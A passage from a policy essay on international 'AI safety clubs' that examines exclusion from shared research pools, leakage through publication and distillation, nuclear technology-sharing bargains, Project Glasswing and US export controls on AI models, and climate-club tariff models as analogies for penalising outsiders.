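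Prestige and partnerships were harder to replace. The Swiss could no longer compete for grants from the European Research Council, which matter more to a scientist's career than a national substitute. Dixon reports that in 2022 the technical university EPFL received 20 percent fewer invitations to joint projects than before, and 64 percent fewer to networks that train young researchers. Its funding from joint projects held steady that year. Ligentec, a company that grew out of EPFL, moved part of its research to France, partly because of the exclusion. Britain could still compete for the Council's grants and suffered less. Its share of one type fell from 15.3 percent in 2020 to 11.6 percent in 2024, while its share of another rose.

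The EU lost the two countries' payments and some of their expertise. The British payments alone would later average almost €2.6 billion a year, according to the law firm CMS, although the EU also avoided paying the grants that British researchers would have won. Scientists on both sides objected. In 2022, Swiss and British institutions started a campaign called Stick to Science, which the European University Association and other organizations in the EU supported.

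Britain's exclusion ended after the two sides agreed new trade rules for Northern Ireland in early 2023. Talks on Horizon then took another six months, largely because of money. In April the British government published a plan for its own programme, and Cleo Davies of the University of Warwick writes that officials in Brussels were tiring of what they saw as attempts to renegotiate. Britain joined from January 2024, with a right to compensation if it pays in much more than its researchers win. Having a substitute at home probably helped Britain bargain, even this late.

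Switzerland and the EU concluded talks on a new package of agreements in December 2024. The two sides signed the research agreement in November 2025, and it applied retroactively from the start of that year, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Research* (2025). Dixon expected the wider package to go to a referendum, perhaps in 2028. The EU therefore let Swiss researchers back in before Swiss voters had approved what the EU wanted in return.

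The two exclusions lasted three and four years, which counts against the prediction that members would back down. In the Kyoto model, members valued joint research more than the concession they were demanding. The EU probably held out because it cared more about protecting the terms of access to its single market and the settlement in Northern Ireland than about scientific grants. The exclusions were also decided by officials, not by the scientists who lost their partners.

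It is much harder to say whether exclusion changed what the two countries did. Trade, migration and the peace in Northern Ireland would have led both governments to resume negotiations anyway, and the EU also made concessions. The cases suggest that governments in a safety club could keep a leader out for years if they cared enough about the rules. A club of companies would find this harder, because the companies that voted for exclusion would themselves lose by it.

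### Leakage from the pool

Exclusion matters only if outsiders can't get the same things elsewhere. In the Kyoto model, β stands for the knowledge that stays within the club, and the United States didn't gain from joining when β was 0.33 or less. Leakage from a safety club's pool would have the same effect as a lower β. Nobody has measured β for AI, but the pool's contents could leak in several ways.

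Researchers publish their results, which developers outside the club can then use. Suppose a new security technique is worth $2 million a month to a leading developer and will be useful for two years. If it stays within the club, access to it is worth $48 million. If a member publishes it after three months, the developer can use it free for the other 21 months, so membership gives it only a three-month head start, worth $6 million. To lengthen that head start, the members would have to stop their researchers from publishing for a while. Many researchers would dislike this, and some might leave for a company outside the club.

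Open weights can give away more at once. If a member uses the pool to train a model and then publishes the weights, anyone can run the model. Outsiders may not learn exactly how the member trained it, but they often won't need to. A club could forbid members to publish such models, but this would put off those whose business depends on open weights.

Even if the weights stay private, a leading developer can still benefit from the pool through distillation. Members will presumably want to sell products that they have improved with the pool, and the developer can buy access to those products and train its own model on the answers. A member can forbid this in its terms of service and look for suspicious patterns of use, but it can't hide its model's answers from customers. Distillation transfers a model's skills more readily than the data behind them.

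Recruiting more members makes the penalties on outsiders heavier, but it also raises the risk that shared files will leak to them. If each member has a 5 percent chance per year of leaking a particular file, a club of three has a 14 percent chance of leaking it that year, and a club of ten has a 40 percent chance.

Some resources leak less, such as time on a supercomputer, which an outsider can't copy. Hospital records stay with the hospitals if the club uses federated learning, though the answers of a model trained on them may still reveal something about them. Warnings about attacks can leak a month later without much harm to the club's appeal, because developers need them within days and have little use for them after that.

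Economists disagree about how research spillovers affect cooperation. Eichner and Kollenbach's *Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers* describes one earlier model in which a research agreement can include every country if spillovers are not very important, and another in which spillovers help cooperation when countries differ from one another. AI developers also differ, so the second result may be relevant to them. But that model covers agreements on emissions as well as investment, and access to research is not the reward for joining.

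### Making the threat credible

Tol and colleagues thought the threat of exclusion could help only if it were carried out automatically. Members who decide case by case will consider what they could lose and make an exception. If exclusion is the default, they have to agree on an exception first.

Horizon Europe partly worked this way. Unlike the other agreements that Switzerland and the EU signed in 1999, the research agreement has to be renewed for each new programme, so in 2021 the EU only had to decline to sign a new one rather than expel Switzerland. A safety club could likewise give each member access for a year and renew it only if an independent auditor had confirmed that the member was following the rules. This would work for everything except files that a member had already copied.

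Members can still change an automatic exclusion rule if they all want to. Requiring every member to approve an exception would make exceptions less likely, provided that at least one member loses little when the leader is excluded. That member could be a government that cares about the rules and uses few of the leader's contributions. But it could also keep a developer out over a trivial breach, so the rules would have to specify which failures lead to exclusion and how a developer can correct them.

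Members could also threaten something that they would want to do anyway. Eichner and Kollenbach describe a climate model by Battaglini and Harstad in which countries agree on emission limits but not on investment in renewable energy. As an agreement nears its end, countries invest less because they expect to bargain again soon. If a country deserts, the others sign only a short agreement, which brings that slump in investment forward. This hurts the deserter but is in the others' own interests, so the threat can hold a large coalition together. Eichner and Kollenbach added research to the model and found that an agreement covering both emissions and research could keep every country in the coalition.

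AI developers could similarly promise to follow strict rules for five years if all the leaders joined, but for only one year if any of them refused. A company that refused would then face rivals who might soon stop following the rules. This would persuade a leader that worries about a race to join, but one that expects to win might not mind, and everyone else would be exposed to the danger of a race in the meantime.

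A minimum membership works on a similar principle. Most environmental treaties take effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified them. A safety club could likewise withhold both its rules and access to the pool until four of the five leading developers had joined. A leader whose signature was needed couldn't stay out and still benefit from the others' caution. But the leader would know that the weaker developers would be tempted to start a pool anyway, because they would gain from one even without the leaders.

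A minimum can also give too much power to whoever is needed to reach it. Kyoto required ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised ones that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. After the United States withdrew, the others couldn't reach 55 percent without Russia. Buchner and colleagues describe how Russia used its position to win concessions that weakened the treaty. If a safety club needed four of the five leaders and one had refused to join, each of the other four could demand weaker rules.

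*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that, in experiments, a minimum participation rule was highly effective when the best outcome needed everyone to take part. When only some players had to join, groups often deliberately used the rule to block profitable agreements, possibly because they thought it unfair that the rest could free-ride. Developers that have to delay a release might feel the same about a fifth company that doesn't.

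In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) compared two ways of restricting trade to encourage contributions to a public good. Students in groups of five repeatedly chose whether to contribute, and each group could vote to restrict trade between contributors and non-contributors. In one version, a single vote was enough to introduce the restriction, and everyone then chose freely whether to contribute. In the other, the restriction needed at least three or four votes, depending on how much trade was worth, and those who had voted for it had to contribute.

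When trade was worth less, all 20 groups tried the link under the first version, but fewer than half cooperated. Under the second version, only 8 of 20 groups adopted the link at the first vote, but 15 had by the last, and everyone in those groups contributed. Groups that tried the link without commitments and failed rarely recovered. A majority vote without the commitment did no better than letting one player decide. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that both the majority vote and the commitment are necessary.

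This experiment is good evidence for recruiting enough committed members before a club starts to exclude anyone. It doesn't settle whether members would actually exclude a valuable partner, because non-contributors lost trade automatically under the payoff rules and no student had to choose to shut one out and accept the loss.

A club can depend less on the leader by pooling mainly government data, hospital records and publicly owned computing power. Its members would then lose little by keeping a leading developer out, and could do so for as long as it takes. The developer would have to want those resources enough to accept the rules, and the governments that own them would have to stop offering them on easier terms elsewhere.

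## Clubs in which the leaders supply the shared technology

A club with little to offer a leader could instead ask it to supply the shared technology. The other members would accept limits in return for using it. This gives weaker members a good reason to join, but it is less obvious why the leader would accept limits itself.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear technology has the longest record of such an exchange. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear secrecy and began sharing the technology with allies, including France and China, before most of the conditions on sharing were in place. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a Watson Institute summary of research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller, recounts that the two rivals then worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which places safeguards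 on nuclear assistance.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned those conditions into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, they got a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help from the members that had it. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

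More than 180 countries have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of them would never have built any, so the better test is countries that could have, such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden. Even their restraint wasn't due entirely to the treaty, since West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. In the 1970s the United States also threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea and Taiwan to press them to stop their weapons programmes. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they were members, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, although Israel has never confirmed having them.

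Civilian technology could also have helped countries build weapons. In the 1970s the American regulator Victor Gilinsky called nuclear energy programmes the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to them. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that energy programmes seldom led to weapons, because a country with reactors is easier to watch and loses more if its suppliers cut it off. But countries that received IAEA help with making nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue weapons. What the supplier shares presumably matters, because a country that has learned to make fuel no longer needs to buy it from the supplier every year.

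The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 40,000 warheads between them in 1970 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

### India's exemption

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its members withheld most nuclear exports from any country, other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, that didn't open all its nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors. India refused and tested more weapons in 1998. Exclusion hurt India because it had too little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of fuel.

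That September, at the urging of the United States, the suppliers exempted India from their rule. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its voluntary pause in testing. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors on the civilian list. It kept its weapons, stayed out of the treaty and could go on making plutonium in the other eight reactors.

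The suppliers had reasons to exempt India that had little to do with preventing the spread of weapons. The United States wanted India as a partner against China, and several members hoped to sell it reactors. Pakistan wanted the same treatment and didn't get it. The group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected but gave in under American pressure. A consensus rule is therefore weaker protection than it looks when the most powerful member wants an exception.

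A leading AI developer could probably expect terms at least as good as India's, since it would have technology the other members wanted. But exclusion gave India much of its reason to open those 14 reactors to inspectors. A developer that wanted the shared models and data might similarly offer to let inspectors examine some of its products, but not its most advanced work.

### How sharing can hold a follower back

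A leader might also share technology with a rival to stop it from racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a deal in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when being first brings large rewards, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and that the follower must spend 5 to race. The leader can share technology worth 20 to the follower, and loses 6 by doing so. Sharing any more would help the follower to race.

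| Gap | Follower's chance of winning | Expected gain from racing | Gain from sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3% | −2 | 20 | The follower wouldn't race anyway, so the leader shares nothing |
| Medium | 15% | 10 | 20 | The leader shares and the follower holds back |
| Small | 40% | 35 | 20 | The follower races |

With a medium gap, the leader spends 6 to remove a 15 percent chance of losing a prize worth 100.

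The leader could promise the follower money instead of technology. But a follower that had stopped racing would fall further behind every year, and once its chance of winning was down to 3 percent, the leader could stop paying without consequences. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

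The leader would have to choose carefully what to share, because in the example it needs to keep the follower's chance of winning near 15 percent without letting it rise to 40. That is difficult with AI, because a general-purpose model that helps a country's hospitals and factories can also help its engineers build the next model. Technology that only improves safety would avoid the problem, but a leader may want its rivals to have that whether or not they join the club. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War.

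Stafford and Trager's deal binds the leader to keep sharing, but doesn't require it to slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a deal in which the leader and the follower both stop developing more capable AI and continue their safety research. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader paused alone, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed.

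When both pause, each has to worry that the other is secretly carrying on. The leader's head start gives it time to discover cheating and respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheated could catch up. With Gan's numbers, the agreement can hold for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring cost half as much. It couldn't hold at all if monitoring cost twice as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

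In this model, both countries gain from the pause because it makes a catastrophe less likely and neither loses its position. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a similar reason for restraint, arguing that even the winner of a race to superintelligence would put its own survival at substantial risk. A leader that believed this could accept limits in exchange for its rival's restraint. But Gan assumes what each country stands to gain, and the main example starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. A leader that put the chance at 2 percent would have much less reason to pause.

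### Benefit sharing and Chips for Peace

Proposals for AI mostly involve sharing with countries that aren't competing to build the most capable systems. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, describes three things that leading states and companies could share: the means of building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and part of the money AI earns. The recipients would mostly be low- and middle-income countries, and suppliers could require them to follow safety rules in exchange for access.

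Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may be redundant if markets spread the benefits of AI quickly anyway, and that powerful countries could use it to coerce weaker ones. A safety club faces a further problem, because few of the recipients are likely to build a frontier model soon. Their promises could help prevent misuse and chip smuggling, but would do little to change how OpenAI or Google trains its next model.

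*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club that would require more of the suppliers. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states could join. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would regulate frontier AI in their own territory to a common standard and prevent outsiders from acquiring high-risk systems, partly through export controls on chips. The United States would therefore have to regulate its own leading developers, which is a much more definite duty than the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate.

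Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections, and members would review one another. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. This threat would work well against most members but not against the United States, because it is home to the leading developers and the main chip designer. Its allies have some power over it, since Taiwan's TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. But using that power would mean threatening a country that many of them rely on for defence.

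O'Keefe worries that governments may be lenient towards their own national champions for security reasons. He also warns that recipients could leave the club and keep what they were given. Subsidised access to a model would avoid the second problem but make recipients more dependent on the supplier.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has run a small club of this kind since April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so the company did not release it generally and instead let selected organisations use it to repair their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the club started with 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, when the first group had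 already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Members had to meet security requirements, use the model for defence and share lessons with each other where they could. In October they moved into a broader scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires organisations to prove who they are and adopt security controls, and normally to let Anthropic retain data to check for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access, and it works with the US government to review applicants for the highest tier.

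Google was one of the first partners, although it competes with Anthropic to build the most capable models. A leading developer will evidently join a rival's club when it gets something useful and gives up little. But the duties apply to how Google uses Anthropic's model, and it can still train and release its own. Anthropic would have had trouble asking for more, because it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May.

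Anthropic also made the club less exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that the company had loosened its confidentiality terms so that partners could share their findings. This makes sense for security, because the makers of faulty software need to know about its flaws whether or not they are members.

### The trusted-partner talks

The next episode showed how much control a home state has over such a club. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals without a licence from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Earlier that month, the company had offered the European Union access to Mythos.

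The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days later. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the talks covered exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. American companies would supply the models, Washington would decide who could use them, and allies would receive them. The talks didn't settle what the recipients would have to do in return. Washington had imposed the ban over national security, so it would probably have cared more about preventing leaks and misuse than about how its allies developed AI.

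At a lunch during the summit, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Altman proposed an international forum for testing. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Amodei's and Hassabis's companies would be among the coalition's main suppliers, so their support doesn't show which limits they would accept.

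On June 26 the Commerce Department let a first group of trusted organisations, all American, use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised this volatility as bad for security and international cooperation. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department could still withdraw access. Senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, that allies and customers who couldn't predict their access would plan around the uncertainty.

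Such doubts weaken the case for giving up a rival programme. In the medium-gap example, sharing was worth 20 to the follower and racing 10. If the follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader will cut it off at once, sharing is worth only 10, so the follower has no reason to hold back from racing. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, finds that the other G7 members are hedging in this way. They want access to American models but are also putting hundreds of billions of dollars into becoming less dependent on the United States.

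### Limits that leaders have accepted

| Arrangement | Suppliers | Recipients | Recipients' duties | Suppliers' duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | States with nuclear technology | States without nuclear weapons | No weapons; inspections | Civilian help; for the five, disarmament talks |
| GovAI's options | Leading AI states and companies | Mostly poorer countries | Safety rules, if suppliers require them | To share |
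| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies | Members, especially in the Global South | Regulating frontier AI; keeping risky systems from outsiders | The same, and to share |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Security controls; defensive use | Usage credits; public reporting |
| Trusted partners | US companies, with government approval | Allied states or companies | Unsettled | None agreed |

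Existing arrangements place most of the duties on recipients. Chips for Peace would treat leaders and followers alike, but no government has adopted it. The evidence that leaders accept limits to win over followers is therefore mostly indirect.

Anthropic limited itself when it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale. It may have hoped to gain customers' trust, and ITPro mentions suspicions that its caution was partly marketing. But Anthropic had no obligation to withhold the model and could reverse its decision on its own. By June it had put Fable 5, a weaker version of Mythos 5, on general sale.

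In late June, at the U.S. government's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. It called the restriction a short-term step. The Center for American Progress connects the restriction to the export controls that the Commerce Department had imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier. Because OpenAI was responding to its home government, which had just restricted another developer, the episode provides little evidence of what followers could obtain.

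Leading developers have also let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, which gives a foreign government some insight into their work but no power to block a release. The Trump administration asked American developers to stop giving the institute unreleased models, then changed its mind in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). So even this limited testing depended on Washington's consent.

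The nuclear treaty is better evidence that followers can win concessions. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare those of the nuclear powers. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA as well, except those with direct significance for national security. The concession made the treaty easier for other countries to accept, but it did not affect American weapons.

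The followers got more in 1995, when members had to decide how long the treaty would last. They made it permanent as part of a package that called for a ban on nuclear tests by the following year. All five nuclear powers signed the ban in 1996, and France and China, which had still been testing, stopped. The US Senate refused to ratify the ban in 1999. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992, so it gave up less by signing than France or China did.

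The countries without nuclear weapons had bargaining power in 1995 because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was due for renewal, and they gave much of it up by making the treaty permanent. Allied governments could keep more of their bargaining power by agreeing to an American AI club's rules for only two or three years at a time. At each renewal, they could ask for something in return, such as mandatory tests before release that could delay a dangerous model. The United States would have to want their cooperation enough to impose those tests on its own developers.

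## Tariffs against outsiders in models of climate clubs

If the pool is worth too little to a leading developer, club members can try to penalise that developer for staying out. Nobody has yet done this to an AI developer, but economists have modelled the idea in detail for climate change, where the outsiders are countries and the penalty is a tariff on their exports.

### Nordhaus's climate club

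Nordhaus presents the best-known of these models in *Climate Clubs*. He first works out what countries do without any agreement. A self-interested country sets its carbon price equal to the damage that one more ton of emissions does at home. If a ton does $25 of damage worldwide and the country suffers a tenth of that, it charges $2.50. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, such prices average about 12 percent of the efficient level. Voluntary coalitions improve on this only slightly because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, countries gain by leaving all but the smallest coalitions. When Nordhaus started his model with the countries that had accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol and set no penalty for leaving, the group broke up in every simulation.

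In Nordhaus's proposed club, each member must keep its domestic carbon price at or above a target, using a tax, tradable permits or both. Members also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. Other proposals would tax each import according to the carbon emitted in making it, but he objects that this would miss most emissions. American coal-fired power stations, for example, emit a great deal of carbon, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity.

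The model divides the world into 15 regions, which are either single countries, such as the United States, China and India, or groups of countries, such as the European Union. Each region tries to maximize its income after subtracting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and any losses from tariffs. Nordhaus combined four target prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent, to get 44 versions of the club, or regimes. In each regime, the target price equals the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions.

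A club passes Nordhaus's stability test if no group of regions could all gain by switching sides together. With 15 regions there are 32,768 possible clubs, so the computer searches by trial and error. It starts from some club, picks a few regions at random and moves each one in or out. If they all gain, it keeps the change and tries again. Nordhaus found a stable outcome in 38 of the 44 regimes. In the other six, the membership kept cycling. At a $50 target and a 2 percent tariff, for example, the club had about three members at any time, but not always the same ones.

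Without a tariff, no region joined at any target price. A 3 percent tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation at a target price of $25, and a 5 percent tariff secured nearly all of them at $50.

### The American decision

Nordhaus works through the United States' choice at a target of $25, assuming the other high-income countries have already joined. The amounts are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

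| | United States joins | United States stays out | Difference made by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | +3.4 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 | +52.3 |
| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | +44.1 |

The United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining a club that has no tariff, because it pays for deep emissions cuts that mostly benefit other countries. It gains $44.1 billion by joining if the club imposes a 4 percent tariff on outsiders.

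By joining the club, the United States avoids $15.6 billion in losses from the tariff and gains another $36.7 billion by taxing goods from the remaining outsiders. Avoiding the losses would be enough to make joining worthwhile, but the United States would then be only $7.4 billion better off as a member. A safety club that banned outsiders' AI models from its markets would collect no revenue from the ban, so it would have to rely on the losses the ban caused outsiders.

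The punishment is also roughly proportional to the harm. If every other region joined and the tariff were 2 percent, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion a year, while its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to everyone else.

### Strict targets and reluctant regions

Extending the American example shows why participation collapses at $100 a ton. In the model, doubling the carbon price doubles the cut in emissions and roughly quadruples its cost. The climate benefit also quadruples, because the cut is twice as large and each ton does twice the damage. The net cost of joining would therefore rise from $8.2 billion at $25 to about $33 billion at $50 and $131 billion at $100. The tariff's effect would stay at $52.3 billion, since it depends on trade and not on the carbon price. The United States would gain about $20 billion by joining at $50 but lose about $79 billion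 at $100.

Even a 10 percent tariff, the highest Nordhaus tested, didn't bring every region into a club with a $100 target. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. Most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and a tariff that only a few members charge doesn't hurt much. Bourany (2024) likewise finds that a climate club can include more countries only by lowering its carbon tax. A safety club that required a six-month delay before every major release might delay fewer releases than one that required a one-month delay.

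The same target also costs some regions more than others. Across the 40 regimes with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent, the European Union in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. South Africa stays out most often because its economy emits a lot of carbon per unit of output, which makes the target expensive to meet. With worldwide damage of $25 a ton, it would prefer a target of $9, compared with $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. Like South Africa, the leading AI developers would find a common target hardest to meet, but they are also the members a safety club most needs.

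The model assumes that every ton of emissions does the same damage. Nordhaus notes that a catastrophic threshold, beyond which the damage is unlimited, would change the problem. Many combinations of countries could keep emissions below the threshold, and he thinks such a coalition might survive one country leaving but not several joining and leaving. Some of the AI risks a safety club would try to prevent look more like a catastrophic threshold than like constant damage per ton.

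### Why members would carry out the threat

Unlike exclusion from joint research, a small tariff can leave the countries that impose it better off.

Suppose a large country imports 1,000 machines at $100 each and then adds a 4 percent tariff. Demand falls, and the foreign makers cut their price to $98 to keep their customers. Buyers now pay $101.92, of which the treasury gets $3.92. If sales fall to about 980 machines, the treasury collects about $3,840 and buyers lose about $1,900, so the country gains more than $1,900 at the foreign makers' expense. If the makers had kept their price at $100, the country would have lost a little, because it would have given up some worthwhile purchases without getting the rest any cheaper. A country or club therefore gains from a tariff only if it buys enough to push the makers' price down. Even then, the gain disappears if the tariff is so high that it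 reduces trade too much.

Nordhaus relies on this effect to make his penalty believable. He contrasts the penalty with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise Europe's own energy prices.

Devarajan, Go and colleagues, in *Trade Policy as Climate Policy*, are less sure that members would gain. In their model, which has many industries and three closely integrated trading regions, a member suffers when it taxes imports from a country it trades with heavily. If the United States were the outsider, Canada and Mexico would be imposing tariffs on their most important trading partner and would have few other places to sell. Devarajan and colleagues find that a club needs higher tariffs than Nordhaus calculated, and that members' losses could break it up. But they also find that tariffs would significantly damage a single holdout, even one as large as the United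 States or China, because it would have nowhere else to send its exports.

States that run their hospitals and offices on American AI models would be in much the same position as Canada. They could penalise the models' developers only by making their own services worse or more expensive.

### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs. His proposal includes amendments to trade law that would permit the club's tariff and forbid retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) argues that a carefully designed club with trade measures would be legal under existing rules, but admits that some legal questions are unsettled. A country that refused to join might retaliate even if the club's tariff were legal. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane*, point out that China had already threatened a trade war if other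 countries taxed the carbon in its exports.

If outsiders retaliate against a club's tariffs, the club's size determines whether a member does better by staying. Consider trade among ten identical countries, where every member and every outsider tax each other's goods and each of these disputes costs both sides the same amount. In a club of three, a member has disputes with seven outsiders, but if it left it would have disputes only with the two remaining members. In a club of eight, it has two disputes if it stays and seven if it leaves. Considering trade alone, a country does better by staying only if the club has at least six members.

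Hagen and Schneider found a similar threshold in a detailed trade model with Nordhaus's 15 regions. When outsiders retaliated with the same tariff, a large club could still grow to include every region if the tariff was high enough, but small clubs broke up, and having no club was always a stable outcome. In Nordhaus's model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year by starting a club alone with a 2 percent tariff and a $25 carbon price target. Hagen and Schneider estimate that, with retaliation, the United States would lose roughly $10 billion and China about $30 billion.

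Tariffs could even destroy an existing club. In Hagen and Schneider's model, a coalition is stable without tariffs because its members can pass some of the cost of their carbon prices on to foreign customers. This coalition cuts world emissions by only about 1 percent. But if it imposed tariffs and the outsiders retaliated, it would collapse in most of the cases they tested. It could grow only if a ton of emissions did $12.50 of damage, or if a ton did $25 of damage and the tariff was above 7 percent. In a summary of the published version, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, Hagen and Schneider call both Europe and the United States indispensable to a club that uses tariffs.

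A safety club that tried to penalise American developers without the United States as a member would lack one of those two. The United States might also be able to withstand the penalty. Böhringer and Rutherford studied whether the European Union and China could use trade sanctions to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, and concluded that the country may be "too big to punish" (cited in Iverson, 2024, *Tiered Climate Clubs*).

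### Which economies start the club

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, also let outsiders retaliate but reach a more hopeful result. Their model has 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. Members charge whatever border taxes suit them best, typically about 17 percent, instead of a small uniform tariff. A few founders commit to the club first, and the other countries then decide in rounds whether to join. For each group of founders, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon price at which every country ends up in the club.

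| Founders | Highest carbon price that brings everyone in | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 a ton | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 a ton | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 a ton | 28.0% |

An ideal worldwide carbon price would cut emissions by 41 percent, so the third club achieves about two-thirds of what is possible.

The rounds work like the tipping described earlier. When the European Union and the United States start a club at $53, the first to join include Brazil, Canada, Korea and Turkey, which trade heavily with the founders. The new members' border taxes then add to the pressure on the countries still outside. China joins in the fifth round, and India and Australia in the sixth.

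Much of the difference from Hagen and Schneider's result probably comes from whether founders can leave. Hagen and Schneider let any member leave when it would be better off outside. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that founders keep the rules if the finished club leaves them better off than they were at the start, so the club can't fall apart while it is still small. They also assume that leaving harms a country's reputation, and does so more as the club grows, though they check that no single country would gain by leaving the finished club even without this harm. Real founders would have to put up with retaliation for perhaps several years before enough others joined, and if they gave in during the first year, the club would never reach the second round.

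Their results suggest that a safety club founded by the European Union alone might still attract other states, but only if its rules were fairly mild. The founders could get stricter rules if the United States joined at the beginning and helped write them.

Payments might also allow a stricter club. Lashkaripour's *Climate Clubs and Carbon Border Adjustments* describes a later design, by Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri, that combines access to members' markets with a fund that redistributes the revenue from border taxes. This design could support a carbon price of about $119 a ton and cut emissions by around half. Nordhaus had left payments out of his model because he thought bargaining over them would break up the club. For example, if three regions share 300 equally, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third 80, but the third can then offer one of them a better deal. A fund with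 fixed rules would leave less to bargain over, but the members would first have to agree on the rules.

### Asking less of outsiders

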